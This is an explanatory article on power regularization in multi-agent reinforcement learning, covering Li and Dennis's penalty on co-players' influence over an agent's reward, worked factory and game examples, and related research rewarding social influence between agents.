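# Power regularization in multi-agent reinforcement learning

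## What power regularization is and what it is for

Power regularization is a method for training artificial agents that act alongside other agents. It adds a penalty to an agent's training objective in proportion to the influence another agent has over it. The agent gives up some task performance to depend less on what others do. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) proposed the method and is still the central paper in a small literature. Li and Dennis's theory covers games in which the agents' interests differ, but they ran experiments only on teams with a shared reward, so they did not test whether the penalty discourages coercion, in which one agent changes another's behaviour by threatening or harming it.

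### Reinforcement learning with several agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment (such as the positions of the workers and half-finished goods in a workshop) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. A value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy.

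The standard model for more than one agent is a Markov game, in which the agents' joint action at each time step determines each agent's reward and the next state. The ego agent is the one whose reward is under discussion, and the other agents are its co-players. Behaviour is on-policy when every agent follows its current trained policy. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" only when all agents share a single joint reward, and Li and Dennis ran their experiments in that setting. They also assume that every agent sees the full state, which is more generous than Amato's standard model, where each agent has only a partial view.

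In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns the ego agent the highest expected return while the co-players' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), a paper on planning in Markov games, measures the distance from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could still gain by switching policies. The sum is zero at an equilibrium. It leaves out the losses a switch would cause other agents, so it can be zero even when any one member of a team could ruin the outcome for the others.

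### How a team comes to depend on every member

Li and Dennis illustrate the problem with a small factory where agents work together to produce as much as possible. Each product takes raw material and a fixed series of actions. Every agent can carry out the whole series alone, or the agents can form an assembly line. The line is more efficient because agents specialize and work in batches, but it also makes each agent a single point of failure. If one agent changes its behaviour, production stops.

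Suppose four agents each make one item an hour when working alone, but together make six an hour as a production line. If they are trained on task reward, they learn to form the line because it produces six items an hour instead of four. That is the right choice during training because their co-players follow their policies, apart from the random exploration that learning needs, which usually fades as the policies settle.

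If each agent breaks down independently in some fraction of hours, the line produces only when all four agents work, while agents working alone lose only the broken agent's item. With each agent down in 5% of hours, the line still produces more, about 4.9 items an hour compared with 3.8. The two arrangements produce the same amount when each agent is down about one hour in eight. For a line of ten agents with the same 50% advantage in output, the break-even rate drops to between 4% and 5%.

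Ordinary expected return can account for breakdowns if the training environment contains them at the right rate. The argument for a separate penalty is that this condition often fails. A simulator may contain no breakdowns, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an intruder is to take over one of the agents.

### Three problems and one penalty

Li and Dennis argue that limiting power addresses three problems that researchers generally treat separately. The first is system failure, in which an agent breaks down. The second is adversarial attack, in which somebody makes an agent act against the team. The third is a change of incentives, in which a co-player works properly and is under nobody else's control, but stops cooperating because its objective has changed since the team trained.

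In all three problems, a co-player does something that its trained policy would not have done, and the damage to the ego agent depends on how the agents have arranged their work, not on why the co-player deviated. Li and Dennis therefore define power as how much the ego agent's expected return would fall if a co-player took the most harmful action for one step and then returned to its policy. Any other one-step deviation from the same state, whether caused by a worn part or a hostile operator, would lower its expected return by no more than that. An agent that reduces its co-players' power over it therefore reduces its exposure to all three problems.

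The argument is sound for a single step, but of the three problems it fits attacks best, because an attacker may actually look for the most harmful action. A broken agent seldom finds that action and more often stops or acts at random, so a penalty that assumes the worst may give up more output than protection against breakdowns is worth. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals only with malfunction, which it calls underexplored in existing theory. Its method induces faults at the moments that matter most for performance, and the faulty agent can follow either a random policy or a worst-case one.

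The definition fits changed incentives least well. A co-player with a new objective keeps acting on it instead of returning to its old policy after one step, so the total loss can be far larger than the one-step figure. A penalty that applies in every state reduces the problem somewhat, since the ego agent keeps limiting its exposure after the first deviation. The measure still covers only one step, and Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

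### A price on power or a ceiling on it

In machine learning, a regularizer is an extra term in the training objective that favours solutions with some property the task does not reward. For example, penalizing large weights in a neural network makes it less likely to fit noise in its data. Power regularization penalizes the power other agents have over the ego agent, which maximizes its task return minus λ times that power. The weight λ sets how much task return the agent will give up to reduce others' power over it. At λ = 0.25, it will give up one unit of return if doing so removes more than four units of power. At λ = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

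The alternative to a penalty is a hard limit, under which the agent maximizes task return using only policies that keep power below a stated level. The factory example shows that the two aren't equivalent. In an extended version, the four agents can also work as two pairs that together make 4.4 items an hour, so the team loses 2.2 items an hour if one agent stops. In the table, the power being penalized is the loss in output when one agent stops.

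| Arrangement | Items per hour | Loss if one agent stops | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 6 | 6 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| Two pairs | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.96 | 3.52 | 3.08 |
| Each alone | 4 | 1 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.40 |

A ceiling of 2.5 on the loss selects the pairs, because it rules out the line and the pairs make more than agents working alone. No value of the penalty weight λ selects them. Below λ = 0.4 the line scores best, and above it solo work does. At 0.4 the two tie, and the pairs score slightly lower. A designer who raised λ gradually would therefore see the team switch directly from the line, the most fragile arrangement, to solo work, the least productive.

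Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed weights where a requirement is not negotiable. In non-convex problems, such as those in deep learning, a weighted sum can miss some of the available compromises whatever the weight, as happens to the pairs. They also object that a weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another, but not the level that training will reach. In one of their examples, the designer wants a network with at least half of its parameters removed, and a search over weights takes seven training runs to find an acceptable result. They argue that fixed weights also weaken accountability, because lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a stated limit has moved. The remedy they use as an illustration adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the network violates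 the requirement and lowering it once the requirement is met with room to spare.

Ramirez and his co-authors exempt soft preferences from this criticism, and Li and Dennis treat power as a soft preference. In their account, the factory's choice of arrangement should depend on how much one cares about output compared with robustness. A fixed weight is a reasonable way to express that. It would be a poor choice for an operator who needs to be sure that no single agent can stop production, because the objective doesn't include that requirement.

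### Where the idea comes from

The word "power" comes from the study of human institutions. Li and Dennis start by asking how a team or a society should distribute responsibility, power and blame. They cite the social theorists Steven Lukes and Michael Mann, and give the three branches of the United States government as an example of deliberately divided power. Computer scientists had already used graphs and symbolic logic to analyse power in organizations of software agents, and Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern had published a formal account of responsibility and blame in 2004. Closer to reinforcement learning, Alexander Turner and colleagues had argued that optimal policies tend to seek power, and had designed penalties to restrain a single agent's own power. Li and Dennis instead used a penalty to make an agent limit the power others hold over it. When they presented the work at the AAMAS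 conference on autonomous agents in London in 2023, they knew of no earlier study of power in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning. They chose to define power as influence on reward because they could measure that influence and train against it, and they made no claim about how anyone ought to define power.

### Influence on what, and in whose objective

That choice leaves out other meanings of "influence". Influence on actions is how much one agent's action changes the probabilities of another agent's next action. Influence on options is the effect on what another agent can still bring about, whether or not it wants to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies options using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices affect the states that follow. In one example, two agents are in separate locked rooms and only one has a key. The agent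 with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves.

A co-player can have one of these kinds of influence without the others, so a penalty on one kind can leave the others unchanged. A co-player standing next to the factory's main switch has great power over everyone's reward, even if the others work just as they would without it there. If the ego agent copies a co-player's every move, the co-player strongly influences its actions, perhaps at no risk to the ego agent's reward. A co-player that locks a storeroom nobody needs today removes options without depriving anyone of an item.

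A designer also has to decide which agent's objective includes the penalty. Penalizing the exposed agent gives it a reason to become less dependent, for instance by leaving the assembly line, while penalizing the influential agent gives it a reason to avoid positions from which it could do harm. Yang and colleagues mention an objective close to the second option, in which an AI assistant would weigh a bystander's empowerment alongside that of its user, but they set it aside to study an assistant that serves only the user. Li and Dennis put the penalty in the exposed agent's objective, so each agent is penalized for the power others hold over it and not for the power it holds over them. The choice may matter little when all the agents share one reward, because they share any loss, but when their interests differ it determines which agent has to give something up.

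## Power as the loss another agent could cause

The penalty requires a value for power in every state of the game. Li and Dennis measure power as the loss a co-player could cause with its most harmful single action, and they call this 1-step adversarial power.

### The definition term by term

Let i be the ego agent, j a co-player, s the current state and π the policies of all the agents. Then

> power(i, j | s, π) = (r + E[Uᵢ(s′, π)]) − minₐ (rₐ + E[Uᵢ(s′ₐ, π)])

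The first bracket is the ego agent's reward r at this step plus its expected return Uᵢ from the next state s′ onwards, if everyone stays on-policy. The second bracket is the same sum when the co-player instead takes some action a, which gives the ego agent a reward rₐ and leads to a state s′ₐ. The minimum over all the co-player's actions gives the worst case for the ego agent. Uᵢ counts task reward only, so the penalty is not defined in terms of itself. The printed formula has no discount factor, although Li and Dennis's training algorithms apply one to everything after the first step. *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the idea to messages and writes power as the difference between two Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

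The ego agent keeps to its policy during the harmful step, so it cannot avoid the action, but it can respond to the resulting state. Suppose a step in the factory lasts an hour, and one member of an assembly line that makes six items an hour can jam the line for five hours. If the agents wait for the repair, they lose 30 items. If they work alone from the second hour, making four items an hour in total, they lose six items in the first hour and two in each of the next four, or 14 in all. This response cuts the co-player's power by more than half, and the team still uses the line. An agent can therefore reduce others' power over it by getting better at recovery as well as by depending less on them.

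The minimum needs to cover only single actions, not random mixtures of them. The other agents' behaviour is fixed for the step, so the expected outcome of a mixture is a weighted average of its actions' outcomes, which cannot be lower than the worst of them. If one action leaves the ego agent with 0 and another with 3, tossing a coin between them leaves it with 1.5 on average. Finding the minimum for a co-player with six possible actions therefore means checking six outcomes in each state. Power is never negative, because the on-policy return is also an average over the actions the co-player might choose under its policy and so cannot be below the minimum.

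### Two small games

Li and Dennis use a one-step game to show that an agent can do harm without having power. Each player chooses X, Y or Z. Player 2 receives −10 for playing X, −9 for Y and −8 for Z, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 has no power over player 2 because all of player 1's actions have the same effect. This would be true even if player 1's presence caused all the losses. Li and Dennis regard such effects as inevitable, since player 1 had no better action.

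They compare the puzzle to the difficulty of defining blame. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines an agent's blame as depending partly on what the agent knew. Power doesn't depend on knowledge. A co-player that doesn't know which lever stops the line has as much power over the others as one that does. This makes sense for a measure of exposure, because pulling the lever stops the line whether or not the co-player knows it will.

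The second example is the Attack-Defense game, in which two players choose at the same time from the same options. The table gives the ego agent's payoffs, and the last column applies when the co-player's policy is to play X or Y.

| Ego agent plays | Co-player plays X | Co-player plays Y | Co-player plays Z | Power over the ego agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
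| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ego agent that plays X expects a return of 3, but the co-player can reduce this to 0 by playing Z. If the ego agent plays Y, it gets 2 whatever the co-player does. An agent that maximises only task reward therefore plays X, but it switches to Y if its objective also includes a large enough penalty on the co-player's power.

The attack also hurts the attacker. Against an opponent playing X, the co-player receives 3 for playing X and 0 for playing Z, so it would have no reason to attack if it cared only about its own payoff. The definition of power doesn't include the co-player's reward. This is appropriate for a broken or hijacked agent, which may do things that benefit nobody. For a co-player that pursues its own interests, the measure overstates the danger, because an attack that would lower the co-player's own reward counts as much as one that would raise it.

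Li and Dennis also tested a larger version, in which protection comes in degrees. The action F is now the attack.

| Ego agent plays | Return without an attack | Return under attack | Power over the ego agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each move down the table lowers return by half a unit, but the reduction in power shrinks from 2.5 units between A and B to 0.5 between D and E.

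### Agents with little to lose

Power is the difference between the ego agent's ordinary return and its worst-case return, so it is small when the two are close. Suppose the co-player in the smaller game ordinarily attacks half the time. Playing X then earns 1.5 on average and 0 in the worst case, so the co-player's power is 1.5 instead of 3. If the co-player always attacks, its power over an agent playing X is zero.

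If the goal is robustness, it is defensible to exclude from power any attacks that are part of the co-player's policy. These attacks lower the ego agent's task return, so ordinary training already takes them into account. For example, once the co-player attacks more than a third of the time, the ego agent does better with Y even without a penalty. Counting the attacks as power too would penalize the agent twice for the same loss.

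This definition makes power a poor measure of exploitation, though. Suppose a co-player can take up to four items an hour from the ego agent. Its power in a one-hour step is 4 if its policy is to take nothing, 1 if it takes three items, and 0 if it takes all four. The penalty is therefore largest when the ego agent relies on a co-player that behaves well, and it vanishes when the co-player is taking everything it can. A co-player also gains power by helping. If it lends the ego agent a tool worth two items an hour, it has power it would lack if it had never lent the tool, because it could take the tool back.

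An agent might then avoid the penalty by lowering its own on-policy return. In a one-step game this rarely helps, because giving up one unit of return, with the worst case unchanged, reduces the penalty by only λ. The agent scores higher only if λ is above 1. This threshold can be lower in longer games, because Li and Dennis add up the power at every step. If a co-player could destroy a final prize of 10 at any of 20 steps, the 10 units count 20 times and the total is 200. With λ above 0.05, the agent scores higher by never pursuing the prize, although it would almost certainly have received it.

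### Harm that takes longer than a step

Some of the most damaging things a co-player can do are harmless if they last only one step. For example, one agent might supply parts to an assembly line while the others keep a three-hour stock. If the supplier stops for one hour, production continues and the team loses nothing, so the supplier's power is zero. If it stops for ten hours, the line is idle for seven hours and the team loses 42 items.

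The result also depends on the length of time step the designer chooses. With ten-hour steps, the same supplier in the same factory has a power of 42. Simulated environments often have very short steps, so one wrong action amounts to a brief pause. A measure based on one such action will be low wherever a brief pause does little harm.

Adding up power over time doesn't correct this, because the supplier's power is zero at every step while the stock is full. The penalty applies only after the supplier has been idle for three hours and the stock is gone. Another idle hour would then mean six fewer items, so the others have a reason to rearrange their work, but they already depend on a supplier that has stopped delivering. Measuring power over a longer period would have given them a reason to keep a second source.

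Piazza and colleagues describe power in general terms as the effect of harmful actions over k steps, but their formula covers only one step. If k grew to the length of the whole game, the second bracket in the definition would become the return the ego agent's policy earns against a co-player that is hostile throughout. Maximin, a long-established strategy in game theory, handles that situation by choosing the policy with the best worst case. It can be very cautious, because few agents are hostile throughout. A k-step measure would let a designer choose how close to come to that level of caution, but it would be harder to compute, since the harmful behaviour would be a plan rather than a single action.

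### Harm that takes more than one co-player

The definition changes one co-player's behaviour at a time, so it does not count losses that occur only when several co-players change at once. Suppose the factory has two suppliers, either of which can keep the line going alone. If one stops, the other makes up the shortfall, so each has zero power. A penalty based on power is therefore zero, even though production would end if both stopped.

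Research on responsibility offers a way to grade such cases. *Responsibility and Blame* contrasts an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. Each of the winner's voters could have changed the result alone in the close election, but not in the 11–0 election, where a measure like Li and Dennis's would give every voter zero power over who wins. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) assigns each of the winner's voters a responsibility of 1 in the close election. In the 11–0 election it is 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive. By the same rule, each of the two suppliers would have a responsibility of 1/2 for keeping the line going.

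A power measure could borrow this idea and give partial weight to co-players who could do damage only if others failed too. It would need some adjustment, because degrees of responsibility don't depend on how likely the other changes are. In another of the paper's examples, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The smaller voter gets a responsibility of 1/2, since its votes would be decisive if the larger voter split its block evenly. If such splits are allowed, a voter with a single vote against a block of 1,000 would also get 1/2. A penalty based on this number would push the ego agent to protect itself against co-players that hardly matter.

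Measuring the power of coalitions directly takes a lot of computation. With ten co-players who have six actions each, there are about 60 million joint deviations to check in a state, while a pairwise measure checks only the 60 single ones.

There is some evidence that the gap matters for trained agents. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that targets several members of a cooperative team over several steps. It first disrupts one agent, then the teammates who respond, for instance by healing the victim or moving to guard it. Agents trained against attacks on one target at a time had learned to compensate for the loss of a teammate, but were still vulnerable to this coordinated attack. The evidence is indirect because those agents had trained against attackers, not with a power penalty. Still, a one-step pairwise measure has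 the same limitation, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the agents who would repair the damage fail next.

### Combining the power of several co-players

When there are several co-players, each has its own amount of power over the ego agent, but the penalty uses a single number. Li and Dennis average these amounts and leave finding the best rule to future work.

The average equals the expected loss if exactly one co-player will go wrong and each is equally likely to be the one. But it doesn't penalize concentrated power, which the paper aims to limit. Suppose three co-players have powers of 6, 0 and 0 over the ego agent. The average is 2, the same as if each had a power of 2, even though only in the first case could a single co-player cause a loss of 6. Using the maximum instead would give penalties of 6 and 2. The maximum also suits cases where an attacker can choose which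 agent to take over. However, it ignores every co-player except the most powerful, so the penalty is the same whether one co-player or all three have a power of 6.

Averaging also reduces each co-player's contribution to the penalty as the team grows. A co-player with a power of 6 contributes 2 in a team of four but only 0.6 in a team of eleven, even if the other members have no effect on the ego agent.

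Coin Division is the only one of Li and Dennis's test games with more than two players. An agent called the divider distributes five coins among six bins. One bin belongs to nobody, one to the divider alone, one to the divider and P1, one to the divider and P2, one to P1 and P2, and one to P1, P2 and P3. The agents who share a bin each accept or reject its coins. If they all accept, each receives the number of coins multiplied by the number of agents who share the bin. If any of them rejects, the coins are lost. Li and Dennis assume that P1, P2 and P3 each accept 90% of the time.

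The following figures are calculated from these rules, not taken from Li and Dennis's reported results. Suppose first that an agent receives reward only from its own bins. A coin in the divider's private bin is worth 1 for certain. A coin shared with P1 is worth 2 with probability 0.9, or 1.8 on average, and P1 can reduce that to 0. P2 and P3 cannot affect that coin, so the average power across the three players is 0.6.

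| Where the five coins go | Divider's expected return | Average power | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five shared with P1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Three with P1, two with P2 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Two with P1, two with P2, one private | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Five private | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the averaged penalty, the divider has no reason to prefer the second row to the first, although P1 could destroy its whole return in the first and only 60% of it in the second. The divider also puts no coins in the private bin until λ reaches 4/3, where 9 − 3λ equals 5. With a penalty on the maximum, any small λ would make the divider split its coins between P1 and P2. It would put one coin in the private bin once λ passed about 0.44, and all five once λ passed about 0.89.

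P3 shares no bin with the divider and cannot affect the divider's return, so including P3 dilutes the average. Without P3, the divider would switch to its private bin at a λ of about 0.89 instead of 4/3.

The payment rule has another possible reading, because Li and Dennis describe their test environments as fully cooperative, with one reward for all agents, although the larger Attack-Defense game doesn't fit that description. If every agent in Coin Division receives the payout from every bin, the bin shared by P1, P2 and P3 becomes the most profitable, at about 2.19 per coin. Each of the three could destroy all of that, so the average power is also 2.19, and the divider moves its coins to the bins it shares with P1 and P2 when λ reaches about 0.24. It still switches to the private bin when λ reaches 4/3.

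Li and Dennis report that both their training algorithms found the best action at the values of λ they sampled between 0 and 1. If agents are rewarded only from their own bins, a division that is best without the penalty remains best throughout that range, so ordinary training could have found it too. If the agents share a reward, the best action changes once across the sampled values, away from the bin where each of three agents could destroy everything. Under either interpretation of the reward, the divider has no reason to put any coins in its private bin at any λ in that range.

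## Influence on another agent's actions, and why it is usually rewarded

A penalty on power does not account for whether a co-player changes the ego agent's behaviour. Most researchers who measure this influence over actions have added it to the reward, because agents that respond to each other tend to work together better. A penalty on it might seem an obvious safeguard against coercion, which works by changing another agent's behaviour.

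### Measuring influence in bits

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards agents for changing what other agents do. Suppose agent j sees agent k's action before choosing its own. Calculating k's reward for influencing j takes four steps.

1. Find the probability of each of j's actions, given what k actually did.
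2. Replace k's action with others that k could have taken in the same situation, and find j's probabilities after each one.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each of k's actions by how likely k was to choose it. The result describes how j would act if it took no account of k.
4. Measure the gap between j's actual probabilities and the averaged ones.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

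> influence of k on j = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) × log₂ [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s) ]

The sum runs over j's possible actions, and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. Agent k then trains on the reward αe + βc, where e is its task reward, c is its total influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights.

For example, suppose k walks to the factory's loading bay half the time and stays at its bench the other half. If k walks to the bay, j goes there too with probability 0.9. If k stays, j goes with probability 0.1. On average, j goes half the time. When k walks to the bay, its influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Staying has the same influence, by symmetry. The influence would be zero if j ignored k, and 1 bit if j always copied k.

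Rare actions can have much more influence. If k goes to the bay one time in ten and j responds as before, j's average probability of going drops to 0.18. Going to the bay now has an influence of about 1.79 bits, while staying at the bench has about 0.04. Weighted by how often k does each, the average is 0.21 bits.

Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one action reveals about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the reward goes to k for the particular action it took. They expected this action-specific reward to make learning easier. They also tried other measures of the gap between distributions and found that the choice made little difference.

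### Cleanup and Harvest

They tested the reward in two games for five agents, who each score a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare does not recover. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others clean or hold back, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Each agent sees only part of the map and has its own task reward.

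The experiments covered three versions of the influence reward:

- In the basic version, some agents receive the influence reward and act first, and the rest respond. The training program reads the responders' policies directly to calculate influence.
- In the communication version, each agent also sends a symbol at every time step, which the others receive at the next step. The influence reward trains only the policy for choosing symbols. The policy for moving around the game trains on task reward alone.
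- In the version with a model of other agents, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and uses its predictions to estimate its own influence. It needs no access to their policies. It receives the reward only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about those are more accurate.

The main baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the same extra inputs or network parts as the influence agents but no reward for influence, and these agents did worse in all three experiments. The table shows the final collective reward. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method by Edward Hughes and colleagues that penalizes agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's.

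| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat A3C in both games. The version with a model of other agents beats inequity aversion only in Cleanup, and the other two beat it only in Harvest. Inequity aversion has the advantage of letting agents see each other's rewards, which the influence agents cannot do.

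The learning curves come from the best settings that a random search found for each method, with five random seeds each. Five seeds is a small sample, although influence also did better across the five best settings. In Harvest, the researchers dropped every seed in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such a run gets a high group score because there is one fewer agent to overharvest, so it would have looked like cooperation. This correction is reasonable and follows earlier work, but it means the Harvest results cover only runs in which all five agents learned to harvest.

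Collective reward can also hide exploitation. As a comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained agents to increase the group's reward. These agents scored well as a group, but in every Cleanup solution worth more than 20 points, at least one agent scored zero or less. Some agents apparently cleaned the river while others ate the apples. The researchers therefore also scored agents by collective reward multiplied by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still had the highest final scores.

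In one Cleanup run, a single agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, while its teammates wandered about waiting for apples to grow. When the influencer set off, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple beyond its own field of view, and it changed its plans. When the influencer did not head for the apple patch, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Nobody had trained the influencer to signal, but it had learned that other agents respond to movements that carry information, and that they respond most if it stays still the rest of the time.

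### Why a team may need influence

The apple signals help because one agent knows something that the others don't. Influence also matters when agents have to act at the same moment. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which two agents must push a heavy box to a wall within 300 steps. The box moves one square only if both push in the same direction at once, and the agents receive no task reward until it reaches the wall. Agents that explore independently rarely move it. Rewarding agents for affecting each other gives them a learning signal as soon as the box first moves.

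Jaques and colleagues also give a more technical reason for rewarding influence. As the number of agents grows, each agent's learning signal becomes noisier because its results depend on what many others do. They argue that making the agents' actions explicitly depend on each other can reduce this noise.

They also call influence arguably necessary for coordination, which is too strong for tasks a team can plan in advance. If every worker on an assembly line repeats the same action each hour whatever the others do, no worker influences another's actions, but the line is still highly coordinated. A team needs influence when one member knows or decides something that the rest cannot predict.

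Influence can be high even when it harms the agent being influenced, because the formula contains j's action probabilities but not j's reward. If j follows k to the loading bay 90% of the time, k's influence is 0.53 bits whether j finds spare parts there or a leaking gas pipe. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also observes that the reward is for the effect on others, whether or not it benefits the influencer or its targets.

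Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on how the designer weights the two rewards. In a small test game, an agent could free another from a box or just eat from an unlimited supply of apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and never without it. Freeing a trapped agent changes what that agent does, but trapping a free one would too, and the game offered no way to do that.

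### Whether influence through messages must help the listener

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener can ignore them. In the communication version of their method, the listener chooses its movements using a policy trained only on its own task reward, so it will change its plans only if a message contains information that helps it get more reward.

Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents whose actions were more influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Listeners also seemed selective, since an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. These results fit the argument but support it only weakly, because settings that help agents learn well could raise both their responsiveness to messages and their reward.

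A listener that learns from experience will follow messages that help it on average, even if some hurt it. Suppose a true tip about apples gains the listener 3 points and a false one loses it 2. If the listener can't tell them apart, it does best to follow every tip as long as fewer than 60% are false. In this example, the speaker could lie about half the time without losing influence. This weakens the argument by Jaques and colleagues that a speaker has no reason to send unreliable messages in repeated interactions, because it would lose influence over time.

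Whether a speaker has a reason to mislead a listener depends on how the speaker is rewarded. In the best settings for Cleanup, the message policy received no task reward, so a speaker had nothing to gain from misleading a listener. In Harvest, the message policy received both task reward and influence reward, so a speaker might gain by sending others away from a patch of apples and keeping it for itself.

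Threats are a more serious exception. Suppose a symbol reliably warns that the speaker is about to fire its beam at anyone still in an apple patch, and the listener gives up 5 apples, worth one point each, by leaving. Leaving is 45 points better than staying and taking the 50-point fine, so the listener learns to obey. The message does contain information that helps the listener earn more, as the argument requires, but the listener is still 5 points worse off than if the speaker had left it alone. The argument is based on comparing heeding a message with ignoring it, but a test for coercion would have to compare the listener's situation with one in which the speaker made no threat.

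The protection also depends on the listener continuing to learn. Jaques and colleagues note that it may fail in one-shot interactions, where a speaker has no later influence to lose. It may also fail if the designer fixes the listener's policy after training and the speaker then changes, as in the attacks and changed incentives that power regularization is meant to address. The listener would keep trusting symbols whose meaning had changed.

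### Measuring influence on events and on value

Later researchers still rewarded influence but measured it differently. Wang and colleagues proposed two methods for teams with a shared task reward. Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) measures one agent's effect on another agent's next state, rather than on that agent's choice of action. It compares the probability of the next state with and without knowledge of the first agent's position and action. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) also accounts for how valuable the next state is to the second agent.

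For example, suppose an agent at a door is certain to get through if its teammate is standing on a switch, but gets through only 10% of the time averaged over all the places the teammate might be. Under EITI, standing on the switch as the agent goes through earns log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, wherever the door leads. The main part of the EDTI reward, ignoring the discount, is the value of the next room multiplied by 1 − 0.1, so the teammate gets 90 points if the room is worth 100 and nothing if it is worthless. EDTI is closer than EITI to Li and Dennis's power because it concerns another agent's return. However, EDTI compares the teammate's behaviour with its average behaviour and rewards improvements, while power compares a co-player's ordinary behaviour with the worst it could do.

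Wang and colleagues tested EITI and EDTI in a maze where only two of six switch-and-door pairs led to the task reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still treated three doors alike, while EDTI had concentrated on the useful pairs and the team performed better. When every interaction was useful, EITI did better. These results come from five random seeds. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, ran a very similar maze ten times for 20,000 updates and got the opposite ranking. EITI succeeded 46% of the time, EDTI 34%, the social influence reward 25% and their own method 68%. The advantage of including value in the measure, as EDTI does, is therefore less certain than the original experiment suggests.

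*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) rewards an agent according to the mutual information between its action and another agent's next state, calculated as if the first agent chose at random among all its actions. This measures how much the agent's choice could affect the other agent from its current position. A robot directly in another's path scores highly even if it steps aside, and a distant robot scores close to zero. The reward therefore encourages agents to seek positions from which they can affect each other, many of which a penalty on power would discourage. In cooperative navigation and pursuit tasks, agents with this reward mostly did better than agents with the social influence reward.

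Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, point out a drawback of using mutual information to measure influence in one direction, which is that an agent can raise it by adapting to others instead of changing them. If k learns to choose actions that match what j was going to do anyway, k's action reveals more about j's, but j behaves as before. They write mutual information as the uncertainty about j's action before k's action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An agent can shrink the remaining uncertainty just by predicting j better, so they remove that term to isolate the effect of k on j.

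Papers from 2025 and 2026 still reward influence, and some try to distinguish helpful influence from harmful. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines three terms in its reward: influence on another agent's actions, that influence multiplied by the other agent's reward, and influence on the value the other agent expects. Under the second term, if k has an influence of 0.5 on j, k receives 2 points when j earns 4 and loses 2 when j loses 4. Agents using the reward did better than agents without it, but in a single game that the researchers designed for the purpose. *MAGIC* (2026) criticizes the method of Du and colleagues for looking only one step ahead and for not separating actions that help the team from harmful ones with large effects. *MAGIC* instead compares what happens to teammates over several steps with what would have happened after a different action.

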